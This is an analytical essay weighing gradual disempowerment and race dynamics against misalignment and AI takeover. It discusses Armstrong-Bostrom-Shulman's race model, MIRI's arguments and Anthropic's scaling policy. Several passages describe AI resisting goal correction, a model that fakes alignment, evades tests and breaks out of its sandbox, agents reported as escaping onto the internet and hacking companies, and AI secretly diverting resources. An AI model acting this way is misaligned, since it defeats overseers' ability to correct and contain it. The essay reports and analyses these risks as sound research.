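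Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. People might remain comfortable but lose their influence, like Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions have flourished in some ways but who remain marginal within modern states. Or people might be unable to get basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues consider the loss of influence an enormous loss of human potential even if people remain comfortable, so it could be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent.

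They suggest measuring how much of the economy AI controls, limiting what it can own and taxing what it produces. They expect most of these limits to work only temporarily, because the more a limit costs, the greater the incentive to evade it. A country that adopted strict limits alone might also fall behind the others. Each country might accept limits that also bound its rivals, so their argument treats the lack of shared limits as a coordination failure.

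All this could happen even if every AI system follows its instructions. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an online essay about the paper, calls this the "Phase 2" problem, which people would face only after solving alignment and preventing catastrophic misuse in Phase 1. The essay warns that "gradual" may mean only a few years.

### Would the owners lose power too?

A 2025 reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose their income and political influence, but doubts that everyone would, because somebody owns the AI systems. If the systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If they do earn wages, governments can tax them. The likely result is therefore an extreme concentration of power. The reply's author guesses that scenarios where all humans lose power despite solved alignment are a tenth as likely as either such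 a concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

The author also asks how competition could ruin the few dozen people who run the leading companies and governments. They would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and truthful AI advisers could tell them where they were heading.

Kulveit answered that shares and taxes protect people only while the state enforces the rules, so people would depend more on the state just as it stopped needing them. They would also struggle to choose investments that kept their value through such an upheaval. And people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how the government spends them. Kulveit thinks that the heads of large organisations often serve the organisation more than they direct it. An AI system aligned with a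 ministry might therefore put the ministry's interests above those of the minister or the public.

Another reader pointed out that British kings did not lose their power smoothly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. The British monarchy shows that a title can survive without power, but not that powerful people would fail to notice losing it.

In a separate discussion of the paper, one of its defenders proposed a model in which two teams of humans and AI systems compete, and whichever is more powerful at the end of the week survives. A ruthless team tells its AI to gain as much power as possible. A cautious team gives the same instruction but adds that its humans must stay in charge. The defender expected the ruthless team to win, with its humans no longer in control. A critic replied that an aligned AI could pursue power just as effectively for the cautious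 team and let the humans decide later how to use it. The critic estimated that feeding everyone takes about 1% of world output, so keeping the humans alive in the meantime would cost little.

The critic thought aligning AI would be largely a one-off cost. The defender expected the cost to recur, because checking that a system is trustworthy would remain expensive even if the system was perfectly aligned. Teams willing to skip the checks would keep gaining an advantage. In the growth example, a one-off cost would lower the cautious sector's share once and then leave it stable, while a recurring cost could reduce it towards zero.

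*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to make the strongest opposing case. In its scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several blocs of countries. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering systems that tell unwelcome truths. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing. Countries can't verify each other's AI systems, because none will let a rival's system inspect its own. The paper calls this case more convincing than its author expected, but still unlikely. The most persuasive version involves AI that doesn't seek power but is mildly misaligned, giving its owners a little of what they want and using most of the resources for its own purposes. If that is right, gradual disempowerment mainly threatens a world where alignment is partly solved, and technical misalignment is partly to blame.

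### Who would resist, and who would not

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe as events reinforce the danger and meet no meaningful opposition. But people act on what they expect as well as on what has already happened. If customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people's expectation that AI will replace them could cause political movements, conflicts and sudden reversals of policy long before AI replaces them.

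This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but mostly to explain why it would weaken. Still, the conflict Jedlička expects could be dangerous too, so the objection may change the kind of risk more than the amount.

Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, expects between 1% and 10% of people to knowingly tolerate an economy that leaves no place for humans, and to gain power from it until they too are dead. Some might care only about their own short-term goals, while others might hate humanity or think of AI systems as its children and rightful heirs. They could work together without sharing a motive. Critch calls their attitude "successionism" and considers this route to extinction more likely than an early loss of control over AI.

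Critch thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would accept human extinction for the sake of some other goal. This is a personal impression from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, not a survey, and people who say such things might act differently if extinction were close.

Critch divides industry into a machine economy (such as mining, construction, manufacturing and freight) and a human economy (such as health care, farming and education). The machine economy could eventually sustain itself without the human one. Obedient AI would not prevent this, because it would also obey successionists, who want AI to replace humanity. Critch therefore wants to build up businesses that profit from keeping people alive and well, and founded a health care company partly for this reason.

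Successionism strengthens the case that alignment is not enough, but it also gives reason to doubt that the remaining risk comes from coordination failure. Successionists, like a small group seizing power, would refuse a binding agreement to hold back. Their success would therefore not strictly be a coordination failure, although the majority's failure to unite against them might be.

### What the argument has to assume

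Obedient AI systems could displace everyone only if serving people remained a competitive disadvantage after alignment improved. If that disadvantage costs people only a small and shrinking share of their wealth, they can keep most of what they own.

The argument also depends on property rights eroding. If they hold, the owners of AI can live well on its profits, taxes can support everyone else, and even a small share of a vast economy is plenty. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect erosion, but the example of rentier states, whose rulers are still human, shows only that governments can neglect citizens they don't need.

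The case also depends on the owners being unable to agree to stop. This is more plausible if thousands of companies and many countries control powerful AI than if a handful do. It becomes less plausible as AI advisers become more honest, unless leaders ignore them or can't verify that their rivals have stopped too. If a few owners reach an agreement that leaves everyone else powerless, the danger is concentrated power rather than competition.

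Finally, the change has to be slow enough that no single group or AI system takes over first, and comfortable enough early on that opposition comes too late. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a slow change would give people time to understand the problem and use AI to help solve it. That is less reassuring if the change takes only a few years, because new laws and treaties can easily take longer.

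## The case that misalignment remains the larger danger

Competition among obedient AI systems can ruin the world only if even the most powerful systems are obedient, and many alignment researchers doubt that partial success would achieve this. Some also think that slow displacement would not have time to happen, or that AI good enough to obey would be good enough to help rivals make peace. Others point out that humanity has often survived its own conflicts but has never faced anything more capable than itself. Each of these four arguments assumes a different kind of partial success, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

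### Methods that stop working

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the best-known version of this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their central claim, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes, is that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) explains that engineers adjust a neural network until it behaves well in training, and that its goals are whatever comes out of that process rather than something the engineers write in. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but it left them with cravings for sweet and fatty food, which served them well until they invented junk food. An AI could likewise acquire a goal that matches its developers' wishes only until it has options it never had in training.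 MIRI expects such a system to resist correction, because it is less likely to achieve its goal if somebody replaces that goal.

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into Before and After. Before, AI cannot kill everyone or resist changes to its goals. After, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Developers can learn from failures only in the first period, but their methods have to work in the second. The online supplement to their book, excerpted in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to testing whether Bob, a co-worker, would make a safe dictator. His good behaviour in charge of a town would be weak evidence of how he would act with an army, because the townspeople could still beat him up or deny him the job.

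*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* describes how misalignment could still lead to disaster after a real success. In its scenario, developers learn to detect a model that only pretends to be aligned, find out what is wrong with it and fix it. The model is then aligned, so they build a superintelligence. Their methods fail on the new system. A little tinkering could have fixed the methods, but the system gets past the tests that caught its predecessor and breaks out of its secure environment first.

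If this is right, partial success removes less risk than it appears to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of the takeover risk comes from systems weak enough to test safely and 80% from more capable ones. A method that prevents 90% of failures in the weaker systems and none in the more capable ones will do very well in every test that anyone can safely run, but it will reduce the total risk by only 18% (0.2 × 0.9).

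Using several methods together may not help much either. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that layers of protection help only to the extent that they fail under different conditions. If three methods each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all three will fail together 0.1% of the time. If a single flaw causes all their failures, that rises to 10%. A system's ability to tell when people are testing it might be such a flaw.

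The best reply comes from an alignment researcher in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, who expects a long series of models, each slightly more capable and in charge of slightly more, from an intern's work to a manager's and perhaps eventually a mayor's. For disaster to come as a surprise, all of these models would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher thinks it much more likely that failures would grow in size where everyone could see them. Humanity might still ignore them, but it would have had many chances to respond rather than one.

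Both sides can cite events from 2026. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount how AI agents escaped from OpenAI's systems onto the internet and later hacked other companies. These failures were visible well before any AI could take over the world. But Yudkowsky and colleagues also say that OpenAI was slow to admit what had happened and that the incidents turned out much worse than its first announcements implied.

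Defenders of the book answer that even if developers improve their monitoring after every failure they see, they won't know whether it works on a system that could take over until they have one, and a mistake at that point may be irreversible.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that trusted AI systems could each build a slightly more capable successor that people can still trust, so that no single step is very large. But the chance of failure grows with the number of steps. If there are ten steps and each has a 95% chance of success, all ten succeed about 60% of the time, compared with about 90% if each has a 99% chance. The odds would be better if the systems could repair one another's mistakes, and worse if they passed on a hidden flaw.

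Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano*, an interview from November, that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that he is also relying partly on the hope that AI systems will work out a solution during the period of rapid progress. He is far less pessimistic than MIRI's research leaders, who put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively, and therefore want an international halt. But misalignment could be the larger danger even if its chance of killing everyone is below 90%. The many-Bobs reply is a good reason to reject MIRI's confidence, but a weaker reason to think that competition is the larger danger.

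This argument applies only if "partly solved" means that alignment methods work up to some level of capability.

### Takeover would come first

A reader of Critch's 2024 post about successionism and the machine economy objected that AI could cause extinction within a decade only with very advanced technology, which would greatly favour attack over defence. With such technology, the reader argued, somebody or something would probably kill everyone quickly, by design or by accident, so extinction would not require the slow decline that Critch described.

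Critch agreed about any extinction completed within ten years. But the post also covered a slower process that might become irreversible in the 2030s and kill the last people in the 2040s. It applied to worlds that had already survived the first very capable systems.

Recent forecasts of AI takeover leave little time for slow processes. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals when people can no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano told Patel that the chance of superintelligence within a year was about one in three if developers don't slow down.

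Not everyone expects superintelligence so soon. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil sees around a 20% chance that rapid self-improvement will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance at over 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. A slower pace could make takeover less likely. In the online discussion of *The Problem*, one participant estimated that three years of work with nearly human-level AI, before it became obviously superintelligent, would make takeover about three times less likely.

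Coming first doesn't by itself make takeover the larger danger. A slow catastrophe can happen only in worlds that have escaped the fast one:

risk from displacement = (1 − chance of takeover) × chance of ruin by displacement if there is no takeover

Suppose displacement would ruin 40% of the worlds that avoid takeover. If the chance of takeover is also 40%, takeover contributes 40 percentage points of risk and displacement 24. If partial alignment cuts the chance of takeover to 10%, takeover contributes 10 points and displacement 36. The order of events therefore makes takeover the larger danger only if takeover is still fairly likely after alignment has partly succeeded, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

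A stronger form of the reader's objection avoids this problem. If a machine economy that can do without people also contains systems that can overthrow them, a sudden takeover would remain possible throughout the slow displacement, and the 10% would keep rising with each peaceful year.

But the objection leaves open who would use the dangerous technology. The reader was asking about a world that had nominally solved the control problem, and thought a quick catastrophe, deliberate or accidental, would still come before a slow one. If two governments destroyed the world with obedient weapons when a deal would have suited both, that would be a bargaining failure, and so a coordination failure. The timing argument is therefore a good reason to worry less about gradual disempowerment, but not always a reason to worry more about misalignment. It is a reason to worry more about misalignment only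 if some very capable systems are still misaligned, either because alignment methods fail on systems that capable or because their developers never had the methods.

### Aligned AI would help rivals agree

Solving alignment might also solve much of the coordination problem. Christiano defended alignment work as a remedy for the production web, and in the 2021 exchange with Critch he also suggested that more accurate beliefs could do even more good than a greater ability to cooperate, since people who know what is about to happen have a much better chance of preventing it.

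In Christiano's story, machines seize the sensors, and automated watchdogs frighten or comfort people depending on what those people have asked for. Christiano commented that aligned watchdogs would instead explain the risks to people, describe how the sensors might start giving false readings, and recommend policies to prevent it.

AI might also be able to make agreements binding, which good advice alone can't do. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the superintelligent systems of the United States and China negotiate a treaty, then design a third AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce it. No later order or retraining can change that purpose, so neither government has to rely on the other's good faith. If this worked, it would provide the enforceable agreement whose absence defines a coordination failure. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*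 offers a similar hope, in which the first leaders to consult a superhuman adviser see where things are heading and declare a worldwide moratorium on further development. They share the benefits of their AI to bring other governments in, and use the AI to enforce the ban.

*AI 2027* also depicts such a treaty when alignment is incomplete. In its more hopeful ending, the American system is aligned but the Chinese one is not. In its darker ending, neither is aligned and the treaty is a sham. Humanity does not survive in that ending, and Consensus-1 keeps the peace between the two AIs by giving each a share of the future.

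Critch replied that companies release an AI system once it is reliable enough to give its owners an advantage, rather than waiting for the most trustworthy AI they could have. That level of reliability may be well short of what humanity needs to keep its place in the economy. Critch saw the problem as a failure to cooperate on alignment, and thought solving it would take skill at both cooperation and alignment. There may also be limits on what an honest AI adviser will say. A participant in a later discussion of gradual disempowerment imagined an AI that tells a citizen the government needs massive reform, but can't explain how to force the government to reform, because the government's own overseers control the AI.

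In the invented example used earlier, alignment research cuts the chance of misalignment from 50% to 20%, while the chance of coordination failure stays at 60%. Suppose that better advice from aligned AI also cuts the chance of coordination failure to 40%. Total risk then falls to 10.2% instead of 13.4%, and coordination failure contributes 5.9 points instead of 8.8, but its Shapley share falls only from 77% to 72%. If aligned AI helps rivals to agree, that is an excellent reason to work on alignment, but it doesn't make misalignment the larger part of the remaining risk.

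The argument depends on governments having advisers they can trust, which in practice means that every important system obeys its principal and that rivals can check this. It is weakest if alignment works only up to some level of capability, because nobody could then confirm the honesty of the most capable advisers. It is therefore in tension with the warning that current methods will fail on superintelligence. Someone who holds both views can say that either alignment succeeds and coordination becomes easy, or alignment fails and misalignment kills everyone first. But partial alignment may fall between these two outcomes. An AI could be faithful enough never to attempt a takeover without being reliable enough for a president to stake the country's security on its opinion of a treaty.

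### A more capable adversary

Human societies have often coordinated badly. They have fought world wars, run arms races and let empires collapse. They have so far recovered each time, though recovery took many centuries after the fall of Rome. An existential catastrophe has to be permanent, but ordinary coordination failures usually leave survivors, who usually want the damage to stop.

A hostile superintelligence would be different because it could anticipate the recovery and prevent it. MIRI illustrates this with the chess program Stockfish. If an opponent blocks its plan, Stockfish immediately finds another way to win, and nothing the opponent does will make it play less well. Within a year, AI went from never having won a Go match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. If AI makes a similar leap in science and war, people will have no experience of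 resisting anything like it.

It is still uncertain whether such an AI would win. A Lawfare review of the book lists this as one of three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, along with how hard alignment is and what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives. Governments and companies would have their own AI, and if alignment had partly succeeded, much of it would be aligned with them. To win, the misaligned AI would then have to be more capable than people and their aligned AI combined.

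The historical record is also less reassuring than it seems, because only a civilisation that has survived can look back on its record, and people in earlier conflicts had weaker weapons and needed one another's labour. Even perfectly obedient superintelligence could make it much easier to invent and build weapons that leave no survivors. A more capable species can also be dangerous without being hostile. Humans have wiped out many animal species, and driven chimpanzees close to extinction, mostly as a side effect of competing with each other for land and food. But chimpanzees never had humans working for them, whereas obedient AI systems would work for people, who would at least want to survive themselves.

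So the record gives fair reason to think that a typical coordination failure is less deadly than a typical takeover by superintelligence. It can't show which is more common, or how deadly wars between owners of superintelligence would be. The argument also holds only if partial alignment leaves some systems that are more capable than humans and outside human control.

### What would change their minds

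Critics of the book complain that no evidence could count against its argument. The company Mechanize makes this charge in an essay reproduced in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*. The charge has some merit against the argument about Before and After, because no test on a weaker system can show for certain how a stronger one will behave.

In the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one defender of the book named two results, either of which would improve their expectations but probably not reverse their overall judgement. In the first, current models would almost never fail at the alignment tasks within their abilities, so they would not lie in their written reasoning, delete whole codebases or push vulnerable users into psychosis. In the second, researchers would fully understand GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019. Another participant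 worried that if the aim is to drive failures towards zero, any fall in the rate would look like progress.

Successful predictions would be more persuasive. The book's supplement accepts that engineers sometimes get things right on the first try when they have a strong theory of what they are building. If researchers could say before training how the next model's goals would differ from the last one's, and were right through several large jumps in capability, it would be much harder to argue that their methods must fail at the next jump. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how much the good behaviour of current AI tells us about systems that greatly outnumber and outthink people. Good behaviour does little to settle that disagreement if nobody predicted it and nobody understands the systems that produced it.

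The timing argument is easier to test. It would look wrong if, by the mid-2030s, AI did most of the world's work and people were losing their income and influence, but no system had come close to a takeover. The hope for AI-assisted treaties would fail if leaders on both sides raced even after advisers they had good reason to trust told them that racing would probably kill everyone. The most reassuring evidence about a more capable adversary would be that people and their own AI had contained a series of escaped systems, each more capable than the last.

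## The case that racing makes the two inseparable

Competition affects alignment long before anyone builds a superintelligence. Companies in a hurry put fewer people and less computing power into alignment research, and may skip methods that slow them down. People who emphasise this count most misalignment risk as coordination risk too, so they see little point in asking whether misalignment or competition is the larger danger. They expect most misaligned systems to come from developers who could have made them safer, or waited to release them, if their rivals had done the same.

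### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put this idea into mathematical form. In their model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, which it can't change, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins, and only its precautions affect the outcome. The winning team's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

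Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, μ. If μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, but if μ is small, a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

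Suppose two teams are racing, with μ and e both equal to 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. This resembles a young field in which nobody knows how hard the problem is. If both teams promise complete safety, each has a 50% chance of building a successful AI. But if one secretly lowers its safety to 80%, its chance of winning rises to 68%, and its chance of success rises to 54% (0.68 × 0.8). The other team has the same incentive, so safety keeps falling until it reaches 50%. At that point, a team that cut its safety to 40% would raise its chance of winning to about 60% but lower its chance of success from 25% to 24%, so neither team cuts further.

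The race therefore ends in disaster half the time. Each team has a 25% chance of success, instead of the 50% it would have had if both had kept their promises. Both would have accepted an enforceable agreement, so this is a coordination failure in the strict sense. It is also a technical failure, because precautions that didn't slow the teams down would have let them work at full speed in complete safety.

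When nobody knows any team's capability, the general formula is:

risk of disaster = 1 − μ ÷ (e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n

Extra teams increase the risk because a team's recklessness does harm only if that team wins, so a team with one chance in five of winning has less reason to be careful than a team with one chance in two. The risk also depends on what the teams know about each other.

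| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

If everyone knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but it has to lower its safety until the runner-up would rather lose than take the risk needed to overtake it. At full enmity, a team with a lead of 0.3 can maintain only 30% safety. A smaller lead forces safety lower still, so the closest races are the most dangerous.

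If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the greatest risks because they need to in order to compete. When capability matters a great deal, adding teams can then make the race safer, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to come first. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

Nobody has measured μ or e for real AI companies, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that teams know how much risk they are taking, but a company might release a dangerous system because it believes the system is safe. It could make that mistake even if it had no rivals.

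Another simplification is that the teams race only once. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) explains that competitors who meet repeatedly can sometimes sustain restraint if they care enough about the future and can detect and punish cheating. AI companies compete over one model after another, but a company that expects its next model to win outright expects no later round in which rivals could punish it.

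### Making safety cheaper

Armstrong and colleagues fix the cost of safety, but it is easy to vary. If t is the alignment tax, the score becomes c − t × s. Halving the tax has the same effect as doubling μ, since both reduce how much a team can gain by cutting corners. For two teams with μ and e equal to 1, the risk is:

| Alignment tax (t) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's |
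|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 10% |

So technical progress can make a race safe without any agreement, but the tax may have to be very low. If the teams know how close they are, a 10% chance of disaster remains even after researchers cut the tax by 90%. Real AI companies know a good deal about each other from product launches and published test results, so the right-hand column is probably closer to their situation.

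Lowering the tax helps because teams respond by taking more precautions, but other safety advances can lead them to take fewer. Suppose researchers publish a free technique that prevents 60% of disasters, however careful a team is otherwise. In the original two-team example, where nobody knows any team's capability, this would cut the risk from 50% to 20% if the teams stayed as careful as before. But each team's other precautions would now prevent fewer disasters while slowing it down just as much. In equilibrium, both teams drop those precautions entirely to develop faster, so the risk falls only to 40% and two thirds of the potential reduction is lost.

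A smaller advance can even increase the risk. If the technique prevents only 20% of disasters, the teams cut their other precautions from 50% to 25%, and the risk rises to 60%. This is an extreme case of what economists call risk compensation, the worry that people in safer cars will drive faster. Real companies don't adjust their precautions this precisely, and some would keep the old ones out of habit or because the law required it. A law or agreement that held the other precautions fixed would preserve the technique's full benefit. How much a technical advance reduces the risk can therefore depend on whether developers can coordinate.

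The model assumes that complete safety is achievable with enough sacrifice. Suppose instead that the best known methods provide at most 80% safety. The two teams would still choose 50%, and an agreement to end the race and use the best methods would cut the risk from 50% to 20%, a reduction of 60%. If the best methods provided 50% safety or less, both teams would use them fully even while racing, and an agreement to be more careful would not reduce the risk. Racing makes misalignment worse only if developers know how to be safer than they choose to be, or could learn how if they had more time.

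### How much more time would help

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has estimated the risk of AI takeover under a range of plans that differ in how hard the world tries. Plan D is roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place. Plan A, at the other end of the range, involves a strong international agreement, real enforcement and a slowdown. Greenblatt tentatively puts the risk at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an online essay that describes these estimates, attributes most of the reduction to political will, partly because it would give people time to apply the technical work.

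All of this risk comes from misaligned AI, so solving alignment completely would remove all 45 points. But moving from Plan D to Plan A would remove 38 of them (84%) even without a complete solution to alignment. If we treat that move as the end of coordination failure, the Shapley rule assigns 19 points (42%) to coordination failure and 26 (58%) to misalignment.

But 84% is probably too high for coordination failure in the strict sense. If only ten people in a company are trying to make its AI safe, its managers may not believe that the danger is serious, and better evidence might change their behaviour more than a way to enforce promises would. Greenblatt's figures are also one person's tentative judgement about takeover, and they don't cover wars between the owners of obedient AI.

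MIRI considers misalignment by far the greatest danger, but its main proposal is political. It wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely, and regards this as the only acceptable response to the risk of takeover. MIRI researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher compared four scenarios for governing AI and preferred "Off Switch and Halt", in which countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development and then use them. According to *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, this strategy depends on the fewest conditions and could succeed in several ways.

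If nobody knows how to align superintelligence, every government has a selfish reason to want a halt, and the difficulty is making sure the others halt too. MIRI can therefore consistently attribute nearly all the risk to misalignment and expect coordination to remove most of that risk.

MIRI and Greenblatt seem to disagree mainly about how quickly extra time would raise the chance of successful alignment. Greenblatt estimates that a well-enforced slowdown would leave only a modest risk. MIRI expects current methods to fail on superintelligence even when used carefully, so a few extra years would mostly postpone the catastrophe unless researchers found a very different approach. This matters for proposals such as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A decade could remove most of the takeover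 risk if Greenblatt is right, but if MIRI is right, the governments would need to be willing to keep waiting after 2040.

### Should a careful leader race?

Not everyone accepts that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable humans in every kind of mental work, makes the world less safe. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the case for racing before arguing against it. People who want their country to race believe that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, that an authoritarian winner would be terrible, and that rivals are already racing or soon will be.

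Some also argue that alignment research depends on progress in AI. Researchers need advanced systems to study, because results from weaker ones may not carry over, and they hope that AI will eventually do much of the research itself. If so, slowing AI progress would slow alignment research too. This seriously challenges the claim that more time would remove most of the risk. The argument is less convincing for work that researchers could do on existing systems if competition weren't pushing them on to the next one.

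Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. If one country races while the other holds back, the one that races gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, they get 3 each, and if both race, they get 2 each. Only the order of these numbers matters.

They reject this picture because it leaves out most of the ways a race can hurt the winner. A race makes takeover, misuse and gradual disempowerment more likely, and a country that expects its rival to gain total dominance might start a war to prevent it. Even the winner might not gain such dominance. Racing also makes the other side more likely to race. They concede that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible.

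If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right, each country's best choice is to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. A race would still be a coordination failure, but an easier one to prevent. Good evidence that the rival was holding back could be enough, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma a country wants to race even when it knows its rival is holding back, so an agreement needs penalties.

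Companies defend racing differently, arguing that somebody will build powerful AI and it had better be somebody careful. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* lists "successful-but-careful AI projects" among four kinds of helpful work, though it acknowledges that many of its readers think such projects do more harm than good. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls his version of this strategy a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes how a responsible company attracts talented people and publishes its safety methods, which puts pressure on competitors to copy it. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. He now wants AI development to slow down but not stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

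In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a reply to Amodei published on 2 December, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's approach encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate, so he thinks the safety improvements don't justify the racing. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can have some of the same good influence without being in front.

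Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports each side. When everyone knows every team's capability and enmity is at its maximum, a leader that is 0.8 ahead can maintain 80% safety and still win, but one that is only 0.1 ahead can maintain only 10%. A large lead is therefore valuable if a careful team holds it. But adding a third team that behaves like the other two raises the risk from 67% to 75%. To make up for the pressure it adds by joining, a careful company has to gain a large lead and be willing to give up much of it for safety.

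### Anthropic's conditional promises

Anthropic has described this problem in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan, first published in 2023, for managing catastrophic risks. In early versions, Anthropic promised not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if necessary. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that promise.

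Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026) now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which Anthropic says it can't commit to alone. The policy attributes this change to "a collective action problem". If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

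An appendix explains when competitors' behaviour would oblige Anthropic to wait. The commitments cover models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

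Neither commitment applies to a close race against a careless rival, which is the most dangerous situation in the model. Under the policy, Anthropic would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, but the company would decide at the time.

The earlier promise was also conditional. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that a footnote already allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. They argue that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if others did not match them, and now starts with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund think the collective action problem is real, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would have broken. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their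 own commitments.

The revision shows how the burden of safety measures affects a company's behaviour. In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) says that it introduced one set of stronger safeguards alone without an unreasonable burden, but that later ones might be impossible without collective action. For example, Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he saw no plausible way to protect Anthropic's models against theft by governments within about two years except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. These examples concern theft and misuse more than alignment. Still, a company that can't adopt such demanding safeguards while its rivals race ahead may not be able to adopt equally demanding alignment measures.

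Karnofsky also thought the old policy put pressure on the people judging the risks. If they declared a model dangerous enough, Anthropic would have to pause, which could badly damage the company. He doesn't think their judgements were unreasonable, but he felt the pressure. Competition could therefore make misalignment harder to recognise as well as harder to fix.

Yet Karnofsky rejects the idea that the race to powerful AI is a coordination problem, and says that current conditions don't fit the prisoner's dilemma. He argues that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. A prisoner's dilemma predicts the same thing, so his objection works only if those companies would also refuse a pause that bound everyone. In that case, competition could still lead developers to release misaligned AI, but that would not be a coordination failure in the strict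 sense, and a government would have to force the unwilling companies to stop.

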